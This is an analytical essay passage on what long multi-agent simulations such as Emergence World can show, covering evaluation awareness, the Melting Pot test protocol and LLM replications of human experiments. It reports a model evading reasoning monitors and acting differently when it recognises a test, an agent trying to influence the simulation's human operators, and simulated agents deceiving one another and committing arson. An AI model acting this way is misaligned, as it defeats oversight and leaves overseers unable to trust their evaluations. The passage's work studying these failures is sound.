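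Evaluation awareness remains a problem in the newest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published safety report on the model, lists it as a limitation of the alignment tests. The card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Good behaviour by a current model in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave when deployed than the same behaviour by a model from 2024.

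*Emergence World* does little to hide that it is a simulation. The prompt tells each agent that it is an AI in an agent civilisation and names the model that powers it. One agent, Mira, even posted messages on billboards to test whether they could influence the humans running the simulation.

In most safety tests, a model that recognises the test looks safer than it is. In a simulated town, recognising the simulation could make a model look either better or worse. A Claude agent might treat a tool marked "criminal" as a test and leave it alone. A Gemini agent might burn down the library because it sees the town as a game with no real victims, but never damage a company's servers. The study cannot distinguish these cases, so its crime rates are not upper or lower limits on misbehaviour in deployment.

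One way to reduce the problem is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI has a new model continue anonymised conversations with an earlier one, so the situations are as realistic as possible. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* also lists a study of how agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and production. Replaying conversations works less well for groups of agents, because once the new model acts differently from the old one, the other agents' recorded replies no longer fit and researchers have to simulate new ones.

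### Testing agents with strangers

Deployed agents will meet agents that their developers have never seen. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Their test suite, Melting Pot, has over 80 scenarios for testing how learning agents behave with unfamiliar agents.

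Each scenario combines a *substrate*, which is the physical world and its rules, with a *background population* of agents. The test works as follows:

1. The agents under test, called the focal population, train in the substrate for as long as their developers like. They never meet the background population during training.
2. The testers fill some places with focal agents and the rest with background agents.
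3. The agents play without further training.
4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone:

   score = (1/m) · Σ c_i · E[R_i],

   where c_i is 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 otherwise, m is the number of focal agents and E[R_i] is player i's expected reward.

In *resident mode* the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In *visitor mode* they are the minority and often have to work out the others' conventions. A third mode, *universalization*, fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if every agent behaved that way. An orchard agent that overharvests while its neighbours hold back could do very well as a visitor but ruin the orchard in universalization mode.

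Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. So cooperation within a familiar group is poor evidence of how agents will behave outside it. This result comes from small neural networks in 2021 and concerns rewards rather than norms, so it is unclear whether it holds for language models.

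The protocol is useful beyond those networks because it keeps the unfamiliar background agents fixed. In the mixed town, every model had new neighbours and all the neighbours adapted to one another, so we can't tell which change mattered. A Melting Pot version would use the same background agents each time and swap only the focal model. It could also replace the reward in the formula with violations per opportunity and separately report harm to the background agents, a secondary measure that Leibo and colleagues suggest. The test would have to cover several mixtures, since a vendor's agents might make up 20% of one marketplace and 90% of another.

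### From simulated agents to people

Some researchers hope that simulated societies can also show how people would respond to a rule. Findings about people are harder to transfer to the real world, because a simulation of AI agents can use the same model that a company will deploy, while a simulation of people has to use a substitute for them.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, argue that researchers should treat replicating a human experiment with AI agents as translation. They divide the translation into four layers. A foundation model replaces the living person, an agent with a persona replaces the research subject, and researchers need equivalents for the experimental intervention and for the interaction between subjects. At every layer, researchers can copy the original literally or spell out something the human study took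 for granted. For example, people in a discussion just talk, while agents may need fixed turns.

Deck and colleagues ask researchers to document all these choices, partly to prevent what they call translation hacking, or adjusting the design until the desired result appears. They tested the method on an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which participants had to agree on a principle for distributing income in a hypothetical society, without knowing which income class they would belong to. Both people and AI agents favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off.

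The AI groups, however, converged on this principle much more strongly than the human groups. Their judgements also changed with the model and with the language the personas were written in. Reporting only the most popular principle would have made this look like a successful replication, even though the simulation lost much of the disagreement among people. That would matter to policy makers, who often need to know how many people will object to a rule.

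Large replication projects have found similar results. In one, cited by Deck and colleagues, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. They reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interaction effects, in which the influence of one factor depends on another. Predictions about norms often depend on such interactions, for example when a fine works only on people who expect their neighbours to comply.

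Kammler (2025), in *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations*, takes an older approach, in which the programmer specifies how agents reason about norms. The aim is to let policy makers test a policy on an artificial population before using it on a real one. Kammler names two main difficulties. Agents must respond to norms as people do, including by breaking them and looking for ways around them. Policy makers must also be able to understand the simulation and change its norms while it runs.

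Kammler's agents therefore store each norm as an explicit object and consider what it means for their own needs and values. The thesis demonstrates this with restaurant owners and guests, first without the norm, then with agents that always obey it, and finally with agents that respond in different ways. It averages the results over 20 repetitions, which is easy with simple agents but expensive with language models. The tool for policy makers is still preliminary. Agents like these are also only as realistic as the motives their designers give them, so they can show what follows from assumptions about people but not that those assumptions are right.

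Describing agents in human terms can hide this difference. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks readers to examine critically whether concepts such as collective intelligence still hold when applied to agents instead of people. In *Emergence World*, "crime" means a successful call to one of three tools, and "governance" means proposals and votes. These terms are convenient, but they suggest motives and institutions that counts of these actions do not measure.

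### What a long run is good for

Supporters and critics of long simulations both urge caution in interpreting the results. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University describes *Emergence World* as a way to "stress-test a possibility space", not a direct forecast. Adrian Kosowski of the AI company Pathway warns against reading too much into single runs, and argues that such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain what happens in them.

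Long simulations are most useful for finding out whether something can happen at all. One run is enough to show that agents with a clean record for nine days can start to deceive each other, that a population can die out without much crime, and that an agent with a clean record can retaliate against an arsonist. Short tests of single agents would have missed all of this. Developers who had not thought of these failures can now test for them.

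One run cannot show how likely any of this is. The incentives were also unusual, because agents died when they ran out of credits and could gain influence by punching a colleague. Few deployed agents face either condition. The OECD nevertheless included the study in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The summary in its entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), mentions the risks of deploying autonomous AI in the real world.

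Emergence AI's main advice to designers is to make misuse impossible wherever they can, using software gates that check an action's preconditions before it runs. The advice is sensible, but the study provides little evidence for it, because all five towns had the same gates and every agent could use the crime tools. Evidence for gates comes from experiments that vary them, such as X's.

A simulation would be more informative about a particular deployment if it copied that deployment's tools, permissions and likely partners. Ruling out a 5% chance of a serious failure would still take about 60 runs without one, or 9,000 agent-days in towns of this size. Because the platform keeps a full record, researchers could save time by restarting many copies from a stored state, such as the ninth day in the Claude world. But copies that share a past are not independent, so they would show what can follow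 from that history but not how often such a history arises.
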